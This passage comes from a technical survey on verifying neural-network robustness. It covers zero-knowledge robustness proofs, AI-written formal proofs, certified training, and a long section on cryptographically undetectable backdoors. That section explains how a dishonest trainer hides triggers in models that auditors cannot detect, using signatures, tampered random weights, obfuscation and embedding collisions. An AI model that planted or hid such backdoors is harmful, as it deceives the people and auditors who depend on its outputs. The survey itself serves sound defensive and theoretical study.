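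The size of a proof and the time needed to check it depend mainly on how often the tool had to split the problem. A proof with 100,000 subproblems and 10,000 multipliers for each contains a billion numbers, or about 8 gigabytes in double precision. The checker doesn't repeat the search, but it has to repeat the arithmetic for every subproblem and account for its own rounding. Exact fractions avoid rounding errors but grow longer with each multiplication, so Tobler and colleagues cut them off at 16 decimal places and added a bound on the error. Murray calculated the same kind of bound in double precision while tracking the rounding error, and found this orders of magnitude faster than exact fractions.

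### Certificates for a secret model

A checker of this kind needs the weights, which Snoogle may refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by convincing the bank that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Azkaban* (Baluta and colleagues, 2026) and *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describe systems that produce such proofs of robustness. PANDA, the system by Zhong and colleagues, works as follows.

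1. Snoogle publishes a commitment to its weights. The commitment reveals nothing about them, but Snoogle can't later find different weights that match it.
2. The bank and Snoogle agree on an input and a radius. The network's architecture is public.
3. Snoogle privately runs CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, and commits to all the intermediate bounds as well.
4. Snoogle proves that the committed numbers satisfy every equation and inequality in the calculation, and that the final bound rules out a change of label.

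The commitment prevents Snoogle from preparing a convenient network for each application, but Snoogle could still certify one network and use another to answer customers. The bank therefore also needs proof that its answers come from the committed weights, which other zero-knowledge systems can provide for individual answers.

The arithmetic is harder than in an ordinary verifier. These cryptographic proofs work in a finite field, in this case the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Addition and multiplication are exact, but the prover has to scale decimals and round them to whole numbers. With three decimal places, 0.7312 becomes 731. After each multiplication, the prover has to divide by the scale and round again.

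This rounding can make a certificate false even if the cryptography is perfect. Suppose the exact upper bound on a rival's lead is 0.0004, so the rival might win. Rounding down to three decimals makes the bound 0, and the system certifies that the rival never gets ahead. Baluta and colleagues identified this gap in earlier protocols, which translated verifiers for real numbers into finite fields without accounting for the rounding. They note that computing in finite fields loses more precision than ordinary implementations do.

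Azkaban accounts for rounding with interval analysis that always rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up. If one number lies between 0.731 and 0.732 and another between 1.204 and 1.205, their product lies between 0.880124 and 0.88206. Rounding outwards gives 0.880 to 0.883, which still contains the true product. Because this widens the bounds, some true claims may fail verification. Baluta and colleagues had to design new methods for sums of products and for division, because a finite field has no natural notion of "larger".

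ReLU neurons also create a privacy problem. A verifier treats a neuron differently depending on whether its sum is always positive, always negative or undecided, and a proof that revealed which case applied would leak information about the weights. Both systems avoid this. For smooth neurons such as the sigmoid, PANDA has to show that a straight line stays above a curve over a whole interval. The gap between them can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where the curve and the line have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has at most two points with that slope, so four checks are enough. Zhong and colleagues write these checks the same way in every case.

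These are PANDA's average results on one processor core for handwritten digits:

| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 hidden neurons, ReLU | 23 seconds | 1 second | 3 MB |
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, ReLU | 1 minute 42 seconds | 5 seconds | 9 MB |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer, ReLU | 3 minutes 46 seconds | 10 seconds | 17 MB |
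| The same with sigmoid neurons | 5 minutes 27 seconds | 14 seconds | 31 MB |

The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters. CROWN alone takes less than half a second on them, so keeping the model secret multiplies the computing time by several hundred. To estimate the four-layer ReLU network's robust risk to within one percentage point, Snoogle would need to prove 18,445 cases. Proving them would take about 48 days on one core, and the bank would need about two days to check the proofs, though the work can be split across cores. The bank should choose the cases itself, because Snoogle could otherwise show only the proofs that succeed.

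These figures overstate PANDA's security. Zhong and colleagues checked the effect of rounding only by experiment, and they suggest Azkaban's interval analysis as a possible way to prove that rounding is harmless. The code they timed also leaves out the zero-knowledge protections, which they expect to add only a small constant factor to the proving time. They report that PANDA proves faster than Azkaban and produces much smaller proofs. Azkaban handles convolutional networks and proves individual fairness, a related property, up to a hundred times faster than the previous best system.

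Baluta and colleagues believe Azkaban is the first zero-knowledge solution for certifying robustness, but that depends on whether FairProof, a 2024 system, counts. Zhong and colleagues say FairProof can certify local robustness, though only for networks with about 100 parameters. Han (2025), in *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, tried a check that needs less computation. It runs small synthetic networks on verifiably random inputs, which gives probabilistic evidence instead of a worst-case proof.

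If the bank wants to keep its customers' applications secret too, the two companies can run the verifier jointly on encrypted data. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, did this in 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. But according to Zhong and colleagues, the method assumes that Snoogle follows the protocol, and nobody else can check the result afterwards. The method therefore doesn't suit the bank, which does not trust Snoogle to follow the protocol.

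### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, the work of writing proofs was a good reason to leave verifiers unverified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The method turns existing tests, which run a program on random inputs, into statements about all inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq and hundreds of previously unnoticed bugs.

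EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. Such a proof would not have caught the tied-scores bug in the certifier by Leino and colleagues, because the program ran normally and returned the wrong answer.

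Verifiers need a proof that their answers are right, and they have an advantage over most software because their specification is short. If the tool reports that a property holds, no permitted input may violate it. OpenNET reports that Claude has proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which compresses data, conforms to its published standard. Murray developed the Rocq theory of floating-point certification with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally checked the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. These parts still need a careful human reader because Rocq checks that a theorem follows, but not that it is the theorem the bank wanted.

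It therefore seems realistic to expect proved-correct checkers soon, and perhaps proved-correct versions of whole tools such as Vibecheck, which an AI model wrote. The same labour could extend the proofs to floating point, where the error analysis is long and tedious but well understood.

Verification would still be NP-hard even if verifiers had no bugs. A bug-free α,β-CROWN would still have run out of time on the 77 vision-transformer instances it left undecided in 2026, unless someone had also improved its search or trained the networks to be easier to verify.

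## Undetectable backdoors: when weights and training data are not enough

When α,β-CROWN runs out of time on an honestly trained network, a better search may later settle the question. A dishonest trainer can cause a worse problem by building a model with a flaw that no efficient program will find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in the 2022 paper that introduced Snoogle and the bank. Their result covers every model if the bank can only query it, but just two simple learning methods if the bank also sees the weights and training data.

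### What it means for two models to look alike

The theorems compare the honest training procedure that the bank ordered with a dishonest one that returns a model and a secret key. Given an input *x*, anyone with the key can quickly compute another input within a fixed small distance of *x* that gets the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if the bank can't tell which procedure produced its model.

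Cryptographers have an exact definition of "can't tell", which they call computational indistinguishability. Let *V* be a test that examines a model and answers yes or no. Let *n* be the security parameter, a number like the length of the key, which the trainer can increase to make the backdoor harder to find. The two procedures are indistinguishable if, for every test *V* that runs in time polynomial in *n*,

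Pr[ *V*(honest model) = yes ] − Pr[ *V*(backdoored model) = yes ]

is negligible. This means that as *n* grows, the size of the difference eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ and every other power of this kind. If somebody flipped a coin to decide which model to give the bank, the bank could do all the tests it had time for and still guess right only about half the time.

The definition covers every efficient test, including those nobody has invented yet. Counting errors on fresh applications is one such test, so the backdoored model must be about as accurate as the honest one, and inputs that trigger the backdoor must almost never occur by chance. Searching for adversarial examples is another, so a search that rarely finds one in the honest models will rarely find one in the backdoored models either, even though the key holder can produce one for any input.

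The backdoor is black-box or white-box undetectable depending on which kind of access *V* has.

### Hiding a backdoor from queries

The black-box theorem assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Almost all of modern cryptography depends on these one-way functions. If they exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester can recognise by querying the model.

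The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input where the two differ. Particular signature schemes can turn out to be weak, and *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. But the theorem doesn't depend on any one scheme, so a trainer could switch to another.

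The theorem requires the input to be longer than a signature and the perturbation set to allow changes to roughly as many positions as the signature occupies. A photograph has plenty of room for a signature, but a loan application has much less, especially if the bank rounds every amount to the nearest $100 before classifying it. The theorem also describes what happens as *n* grows, so it doesn't establish how large a model or an input must be before detection becomes impractical.

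The impossibility result of Ashtiani and colleagues concerned certain unusual models. The difficulty here applies to every training procedure, no matter how robust the models it produces when followed honestly.

Catching a customer who used the backdoor wouldn't help the bank much either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone who has seen many altered applications can't use them to produce a new one, a property they call non-replicability.

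A bank that could read the code still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but it might notice that the model contains a signature checker, which ordinary training would not produce. The bank could also try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model a little further on its own data. The signature checker usually survives this, because further training corrects errors on ordinary inputs, where the checker has no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent doesn't change it at all, although a bank should find that lack of change suspicious.

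### Hiding a backdoor in the random choices

The trainer can fool someone who reads the weights only by delivering a network that honest training could plausibly have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for training methods that leave part of the network random.

One of these methods is random Fourier features. It uses a network with a single hidden layer, in which each neuron outputs the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. Training fits only the output layer, which computes a weighted sum of the cosines and uses its sign as the label.

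The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These look like ordinary Gaussian noise but have a hidden regularity. Because of this regularity, one fixed change to the input, the secret key, reverses the sign of every cosine almost exactly. This reverses the sign of the total, which changes the label. The bank can inspect the weights, the training data and even the list of random numbers without finding any evidence of the tampering.

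Hiding the backdoor depends on the difficulty of two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short steps between grid points in independent directions. The theorem makes the worst-case assumption that at least one of these problems has no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, that works on every lattice. An efficient detector for the backdoor would contradict this assumption, because it would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for both problems on every lattice.

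A second assumption, needed for the key to work, is that the honest total is not too close to zero. The sign reversal isn't perfect, so a very small total might not change sign. If some inputs violate this assumption, the key still works on the others.

The lattice assumption was seriously tested in November 2026, when Anthropic released attacks that one of its models had found. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, explains that the main attack is a quantum algorithm for lattices with additional algebraic structure. This theorem uses unstructured lattices, and Anthropic reported no better attack on systems based on those. The assumption therefore looks somewhat safer than before, but it remains a conjecture.

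The other method uses a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. Here the key raises the network's output instead of reversing it. The backdoor's concealment depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements. The evidence that this is hard comes from another problem, planted clique. In a large group of people, each pair is acquainted with probability one half, except that the members of a secretly chosen subset all know each other. The task is to find that subset. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for the case where the subset is much smaller than the square root of the whole group's size. Several broad families of algorithms are known to fail.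 Still, this assumption is riskier than the lattice one because it requires typical cases to be hard, not just the worst ones.

The backdoor in random Fourier features has a practical weakness that the signature backdoor lacks. It uses the same key for every input, so a bank that obtained one application before and after the change could recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

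### Why a sound certifier must refuse robust models

Suppose that a training method always produces robust models, with no adversarial examples in the agreed perturbation set. Suppose also that a trainer has an undetectable backdoor for this method, and that the bank has an efficient, sound certifier, which accepts a fragile model with at most a small probability *s*.

1. The backdoored models are fragile, so the certifier accepts them with probability at most *s*.
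2. The certifier is itself an efficient test. Its acceptance rates for honest and backdoored models can therefore differ only by a negligible amount.
3. It follows that the certifier accepts the honest models with probability at most *s* plus a negligible amount.

If *s* is one in a thousand, the certifier must refuse about 999 out of 1,000 perfectly robust models. The same argument applies to each input separately, so certified accuracy on honest models would be close to zero. Any efficient certifier that accepted more of the honest models would also accept backdoored ones.

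If the bank can only query the model, the black-box theorem shows that an undetectable backdoor can be planted whatever the training method, provided the perturbation set is large enough. No efficient auditor can then certify from queries alone that a model from an untrusted trainer is robust. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it certifies the majority vote over the model's predictions on noisy copies of an input, not the delivered model itself.

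When the bank has the weights, each training method needs its own proof that an undetectable backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that their reasoning holds for any robust learning algorithm that anyone may develop, but with white-box access this is true only if the algorithm has such a backdoor. Their own example, random Fourier features, is a poor one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that somebody without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder, and credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

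This weakens the example considerably. If an outsider's search finds adversarial examples in the backdoored models, it must succeed about as often on the honest ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. The honest models are therefore fragile too, and a certifier is right to refuse them. The theorem still proves that a trainer can hide a key from a bank that reads the weights, but it doesn't give an example of a robust model that a certifier has to refuse.

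*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) comes closer. It considers trainers who scramble their networks before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. If scrambled networks are the norm, a trainer can hide a backdoor in one even from a bank that reads every weight. A robust network stays robust when scrambled, because scrambling preserves its answers, but this time an efficient certifier does have to refuse to certify it.

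As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, this kind of obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and the result holds only if honest trainers also obfuscate their models. A bank can avoid the problem by refusing to buy obfuscated models.

### Where the argument stops

The theorems rule out only efficient certifiers, meaning those whose running time grows at most polynomially with the security parameter. They don't set a minimum running time for any particular network. A complete verifier with unlimited time would find the adversarial examples in a backdoored model and prove that a robust one has none. This may be feasible for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu.

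Conversely, suppose a training method produces only models whose robustness is easy to prove, for instance because their Lipschitz constants are small. An efficient certifier accepts most of these models and almost never accepts a fragile one, so it can distinguish them from models with backdoors whose triggers lie inside the certified perturbation set. The training method therefore has no white-box undetectable backdoor of this kind.

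So far the certifier has received only the model. An honest trainer could also send a proof of robustness, such as a list of the splits and bounds that a branch-and-bound tool used. Indistinguishability applies to the models, not to the proof. A dishonest trainer can't produce a valid proof, because its backdoored model is not robust. A proof could therefore allow certification of models that no efficient certifier could judge alone, as long as the honest trainer can find one. The trainer has some advantage in finding a proof, since it can design the training with that in mind.

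A proof that the trainer chose its random numbers honestly would rule out both random-feature backdoors, which depend on tampering with those numbers. It would not stop a trainer who follows no agreed procedure and delivers a model with a signature checker.

### Embedding networks and other later results

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box hiding only for networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to deep networks, with a different kind of backdoor and some restrictions on the architecture.

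Their result suits networks that turn an input into an embedding, a list of numbers that a system compares with other lists. For example, a face recognition system can decide that two photographs show the same person if their embeddings are close. The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that compresses *n* input values into *m* values, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and it must stay unchanged during training. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

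The key is a fixed pattern that the trainer can add to any input without noticeably changing the output. The original and altered inputs form a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with nearly the same output. A collision is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where a small change to the input has a large effect. A certificate of local robustness therefore doesn't protect against collisions, since it guarantees only that small changes have small effects, which can be true even when collisions exist.

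The hiding is stronger than in the earlier results because it works even against a tester with unlimited computing power, so it needs no cryptographic assumption. But it is also weaker, because the tester's advantage isn't negligible. The advantage is about √(*m*/*n*), leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, that is about 10%, so a tester guessing whether a model is honest or backdoored can be right about 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that achieves roughly this advantage and prove that no test can do much better.

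The proof that only the trainer can find such close collisions relies on the cryptographic assumption that lattice problems are hard. If they are, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The gap between what the trainer and an outsider can achieve grows exponentially with *n*/*m*.

The honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that nearly all the honest ones must contain such collisions too, though nobody knows where. A slow, complete verifier could find the trainer's pattern by exhaustive search, but it would find similar patterns in honest networks, so the discovery wouldn't show that the trainer had cheated. The bank would be better protected if it chose the random first layer itself, since that layer is the only thing the dishonest trainer changes.

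How much harm a collision does depends on the data. The theorem counts two inputs as different if any value differs by at least one unit, but a user wants similar outputs for two photographs that differ by one brightness level per pixel. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore also ran a small experiment on pictures of clothing. The embedding of an altered ankle boot was much closer to that of the original boot than the embedding of another random boot was. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

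They also suggest an honest use for the key. A trainer could reveal it to prove who trained the model, and anyone could check the claim with two queries. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer could prove this repeatedly without revealing the key.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach based on sparse principal component analysis to image classifiers that somebody has already trained. The main results compare as follows:

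| Source | Models | The bank sees | Assumption behind the hiding | What the key does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist | Flips the label |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier features, one hidden layer | Weights, data and random numbers | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Flips the label |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random ReLU features, one hidden layer | Weights, data and random numbers | Planted clique is hard in typical cases | Raises the output |
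| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Networks that the trainer has scrambled | Scrambled weights | Secure obfuscation exists | Changes the outcome |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | None, but the tester keeps a small advantage | Makes outputs collide |

None of these white-box theorems covers the usual way of training a deep network, in which gradient descent adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive such training. The theorems therefore don't prove that a backdoor in an ordinary deep network could be hidden from a bank that buys the network and reads its weights, but the bank still has no general method for ruling one out.

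### Repairing answers without finding the backdoor

The bank may not need to detect a backdoor to be safe from it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method surrounds the suspect model with a procedure that never queries it directly on the input in question.

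One example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo a fixed number, say 1,000, so that only the last three digits count. The program gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. A user wants to compute 417 + 250, which may be one of those inputs.

1. Pick a random number, for instance 638.
2. Ask the program for 417 + 638. The correct answer is 055.
3. Ask it for 250 − 638. The correct answer is 612.
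4. Ask it to add the two results. The correct answer is 667, which is also 417 + 250, because the random number cancels out.

Each answer has about an 85% chance of being correct, so all three are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure a few hundred times with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The procedure does not identify which sums the program gets wrong.

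Here the errors fall at random, but a malicious programmer could choose them. If the program gave a wrong answer to every sum involving 417, it would still be correct on the vast majority of inputs, but step 2 would fail every time. A defence against a dishonest trainer therefore needs questions that individually look like typical inputs. The trainer can't corrupt many typical inputs without lowering the model's accuracy, which the bank can measure.

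Randomized smoothing lacks this protection, because all its noisy copies lie near the original input.

#### Scores that follow a straight line

The idea carries over to learned models when the true labels have enough structure. Suppose the correct risk score depends almost linearly on an applicant's *n* features. The bank picks two random points on a straight line through the applicant, gets the model's scores there, and extrapolates back to the applicant. If the points lie at distances 10 and 12 and have scores of 60 and 62, the applicant's score is 50. The bank repeats this with new points and takes the median, so a few corrupted scores have no effect.

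The two points are difficult to choose because each must be distributed like a random applicant, even though both always lie on a line with the applicant in question. Choosing them evenly along the line would be wrong, because in many dimensions most of a region's volume lies near its edge. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues worked out how to sample them correctly.

Extending the line magnifies errors. If the model outputs 60.5 and 61.5 instead of 60 and 62, the estimate becomes 55.5, so half-point errors grow to 5.5 points. The magnification increases with the number of features. The theorem guarantees a final error of at most δ if the model is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 20 features, guaranteeing an error of at most 40 points requires a model that is accurate to within a tenth of a point on most inputs.

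In return, the bank needs no labelled data for the repair, and the number of queries doesn't depend on *n*. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and independent of the inputs, the bank can use some labelled examples to measure and subtract any systematic error the trainer introduced. The errors then grow less, and the result for every applicant is exactly right on average.

The same approach works for polynomials of degree *d*, with *d* + 1 points on each line, but the magnification is on the order of (*nd*²)^*d*. For 20 features and degree 2, that is already about 6,400, ignoring constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also showed that growth on the order of *n*^*d* is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

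#### Labels that depend on a few patterns

Their other method produces a complete clean model when the inputs are *n* yes-or-no features and the true labels are close to a combination of a few parity patterns. A parity pattern depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among certain features is odd or even. Decision trees of limited depth can be written as such combinations.

The bank queries the suspect model only to find out which patterns matter. If the model is accurate enough, every important pattern has to show up in its answers, whatever the trainer did to the model. The bank then discards those answers and estimates each pattern's weight from its own labelled data.

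That hint can greatly reduce the computation needed. For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of *n*, the number of features, the best-known approach to learning from random examples takes time on the order of *n*^(log *n*), or about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 features. With the suspect model as a guide, the time is polynomial in *n*, provided the model's error rate is at most on the order of 1/*n*², or about one in a million in this example.

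#### What the bank has to assume

Neither method assumes anything about the model except its accuracy, which the bank can check by counting errors. Both do make assumptions about the data. The true labels must be close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a combination of a few patterns. The inputs must be evenly spread over a known region, or, for yes-or-no features, every combination of answers must be equally likely. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that no such defence can work for every distribution, so some assumption of this kind is necessary.

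Loan applications hardly meet these conditions, because incomes aren't evenly spread and features such as age and income are related. Even if a linear score fit well, a bank with years of records could learn its own from a few hundred of them and would have little need for Snoogle. The defence is more attractive where learning from scratch is harder, as with the decision trees.

The guarantee ensures that the repaired answers are essentially those of a clean model that the trainer had no part in choosing. That model can still make mistakes, and it may have adversarial examples of its own, so the guarantee does not establish robustness either. The bank would have removed anything that Snoogle had planted, but it would still need a certificate to know how the repaired model responds to small changes in an application.

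## Training models so that their robustness can be checked

So far the bank has had to check whatever model Snoogle delivered. It could instead order a kind of model that it knows how to check. This would also protect it from hidden backdoors with triggers inside the perturbation set. But the bank couldn't then use any other kind of model, and the most accurate model may be of another kind.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) applies this idea to one of the simplest classes of models, with a complete proof. Engineers also apply it to image classifiers, which are much larger, but without a proof that training will succeed.

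### Boundary volume

A halfspace multiplies each of an applicant's *d* features by a fixed weight, adds up the results and approves the loan if the total exceeds a cutoff. Its boundary is a flat surface that cuts the space of applicants in two, so an attacker can change the answer only for applicants close to that surface. The boundary volume of a model *f* at radius *r* measures how common such inputs are:

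BoundaryVolume(*f*) = Pr[ *f*(*x* + *z*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one *z* of length at most *r* ]

This definition doesn't involve correct labels. The robust risk is at most the standard risk plus the boundary volume, because a perturbed input can get a wrong label only if the original input also got one or the perturbation changed the model's answer.

Suppose the features follow independent standard normal distributions and the halfspace approves half of all applicants. Its boundary volume is then about 8% at radius 0.1 and 0.8% at radius 0.01. Some applicants will always be close to the cutoff, so Lange and Vasilyan ask only for a boundary volume of this order.

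No halfspace fits real repayment records exactly, so the goal is an error rate within ε of the best halfspace's. For the data distributions that Lange and Vasilyan consider, every known algorithm that returns a halfspace this accurate takes time exponential in *d*. Faster algorithms return a polynomial threshold function, which computes a polynomial in the features and compares it with a cutoff.

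These functions can be extremely fragile. One example classifies inputs by the sign of the product of 1/ε² features. For ε = 0.1 that is 100 features, and the output flips whenever one of them crosses zero. At radius 0.01, the boundary volume is about 55%, compared with 0.8% for the halfspace.

### Building a robust model in three steps

The learner of Lange and Vasilyan also starts from a polynomial, but it controls the fragility at each step.

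1. **Constrained regression.** The learner fits a polynomial to the labels under two constraints. Random noise must rarely change the answer on average, and few inputs may be isolated, meaning that noise would change their answer most of the time. Both constraints have convex versions, so a standard optimiser can find the best polynomial that meets them. A polynomial that closely approximates the best halfspace meets them too, so the constraints cost little accuracy.

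2. **Rounding in four parts.** The polynomial outputs a number, and a cutoff turns it into a yes or no. A random cutoff does well on average for error, noise sensitivity and isolation, but perhaps no single cutoff does well on all three. By a theorem of Carathéodory, a weighted mix of four cutoffs does. The learner therefore slices the input space along a random direction into four slabs, sized according to the weights, and uses one cutoff in each. The number has to be small because the answer may change wherever two slabs meet, and hundreds of slabs would have too many borders.

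3. **Local correction.** The final model makes noisy copies of each input, using noise with a standard deviation of 10*r*. If more than about 80% of the copies get a different answer from the input itself, the model switches to that answer.

The last step resembles the majority vote in randomized smoothing, and a similar calculation shows why it works. Suppose at most 10% of the noisy copies of *x* get the other answer. An attacker who moves *x* by *r*, which is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, can raise that share to at most about 12%. If the altered input gets the usual answer, the corrector leaves it alone. If it gets the other answer, at least 88% of its noisy copies disagree with it, so the corrector switches it back, and the final label is the same in both cases.

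The finished model's error rate is within a constant multiple of ε of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume is of order *r* + ε.

### Checking the form, then the input

Snoogle would send the model and its parameters: the polynomial's coefficients, the four cutoffs, the direction and the borders of the slabs. The bank's verifier then does the following for each applicant.

1. It rebuilds the model from the parameters and rejects if the result is not identical to the model it received.
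2. It finds the applicant's slab and rejects if a border lies within distance *r*.
3. It estimates how often noise changes the uncorrected answer for this applicant, and rejects if the estimate is above about 10%.
4. Otherwise it accepts.

If the verifier accepts an applicant, no change of length up to *r* alters the applicant's label. If Snoogle trained the model honestly, the verifier accepts all applicants except a fraction of order *r* + ε.

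The backdoor theorems don't rule this out because they assume the trainer has much more freedom over the model's form. A model with a signature checker would fail in step 1. Snoogle could still send malicious coefficients, but the noise test is sound for any coefficients, so the worst they can do to robustness is make the verifier reject more applicants.

The corrector has to use the same noise every time, since otherwise the model's answers would vary between runs. If Snoogle picked that noise, it could also hide a backdoor there by choosing a misleading sample. Because the polynomial's degree is limited, a large enough random sample gives accurate estimates for all such polynomials and all inputs at once.

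Lange and Vasilyan offer two ways around this. One is to assume P = BPP, a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. It states that whenever a fast randomized algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question, a fast deterministic one can too. A deterministic estimate could then replace the noise. The other way needs no conjecture, but Snoogle sends only the parameters, and the bank has to assemble the model with noise it draws itself. The bank needs no training data, and it can make the chance of a misleading sample as small as it likes.

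The bank can count the model's errors, but it now has to take on trust how close the model comes to the best halfspace in accuracy. To check this, it would need to use one of the interactive proofs for accuracy or train a model itself.

#### Why this remains theory

The proof requires the features to be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and to have a joint density with a single peak and thin tails. A bank could transform its data to meet the requirements on correlation, mean and variance, but yes-or-no features and a few very large incomes would violate the density requirement. These assumptions affect only the model's accuracy and how many applicants the verifier accepts. An acceptance is valid whatever distribution the applicants come from.

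The running time is a much bigger obstacle. It is *d*^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors in the exponent. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 100^100, or 10^200 steps, and the learner needs a similar number of examples. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires ε to be at least *d*^(−1/7), which for 100 features is 0.52, more than the error rate of a coin flip. It covers ε = 0.1 only when there are at least ten million features, and the running time is then about 10^700 steps.

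The algorithm takes about as long as the best known algorithm for learning halfspaces from such data without any robustness guarantee, and no statistical query algorithm can be much faster, even without that guarantee. For this class, then, making robustness checkable adds little to the training time, which was already impractically long.

### Interval bounds as a training loss

Researchers can train neural networks in a practical amount of time, so they have tried to make these networks easier to verify instead of starting from a class of models with a proof. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are. Certified training uses a loss that is low only if a verifier could easily prove the network robust on the training images.

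Training usually uses interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic that verifiers use. For each training image, the program computes lower and upper bounds on every label's score across all allowed perturbations. It then computes the loss as if the correct label scored at its lower bound and every other label at its upper bound, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

This loss is never below the true worst-case loss over the perturbation set. Adversarial training, the main alternative, runs an attack on each image and computes the loss on the altered image. The attack may miss the worst change, so the resulting loss can be below the true worst case but never above it.

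The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how a network computes it. The two-neuron function 2·ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) never exceeds 1 for *x* between −1 and 1, but interval arithmetic could show only that it stays below 2. Another network computes exactly the same function as

1 − ReLU(1 − 2·ReLU(*x*))

Here ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, so 1 − 2·ReLU(*x*) lies between −1 and 1. Its ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does the result. Interval arithmetic now gives the exact answer without splitting. IBP training favours networks like this one.

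Networks trained with interval bounds, the loosest available, have consistently done better than those trained with tighter linear bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations. The first is that tighter relaxations can make the loss jump when the weights change slightly, which makes it harder to minimise. The second is that training on interval bounds leads to weights for which those bounds become tight, even though they are loose on an arbitrary network. Training on the linear bounds doesn't have this effect.

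Interval bounds over the full perturbation set also restrict the network more than necessary, which lowers its accuracy. Most recent methods therefore soften them. One called SABR propagates a smaller box around an altered image that an attack has found. Another, MTL-IBP, mixes the two losses:

loss = α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)

Neither loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss any more, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, checks the finished network. If the training loss underestimates the worst case, the verifier certifies fewer images.

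### Certified accuracy in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP for a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The wide networks have more neurons in each layer. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
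|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
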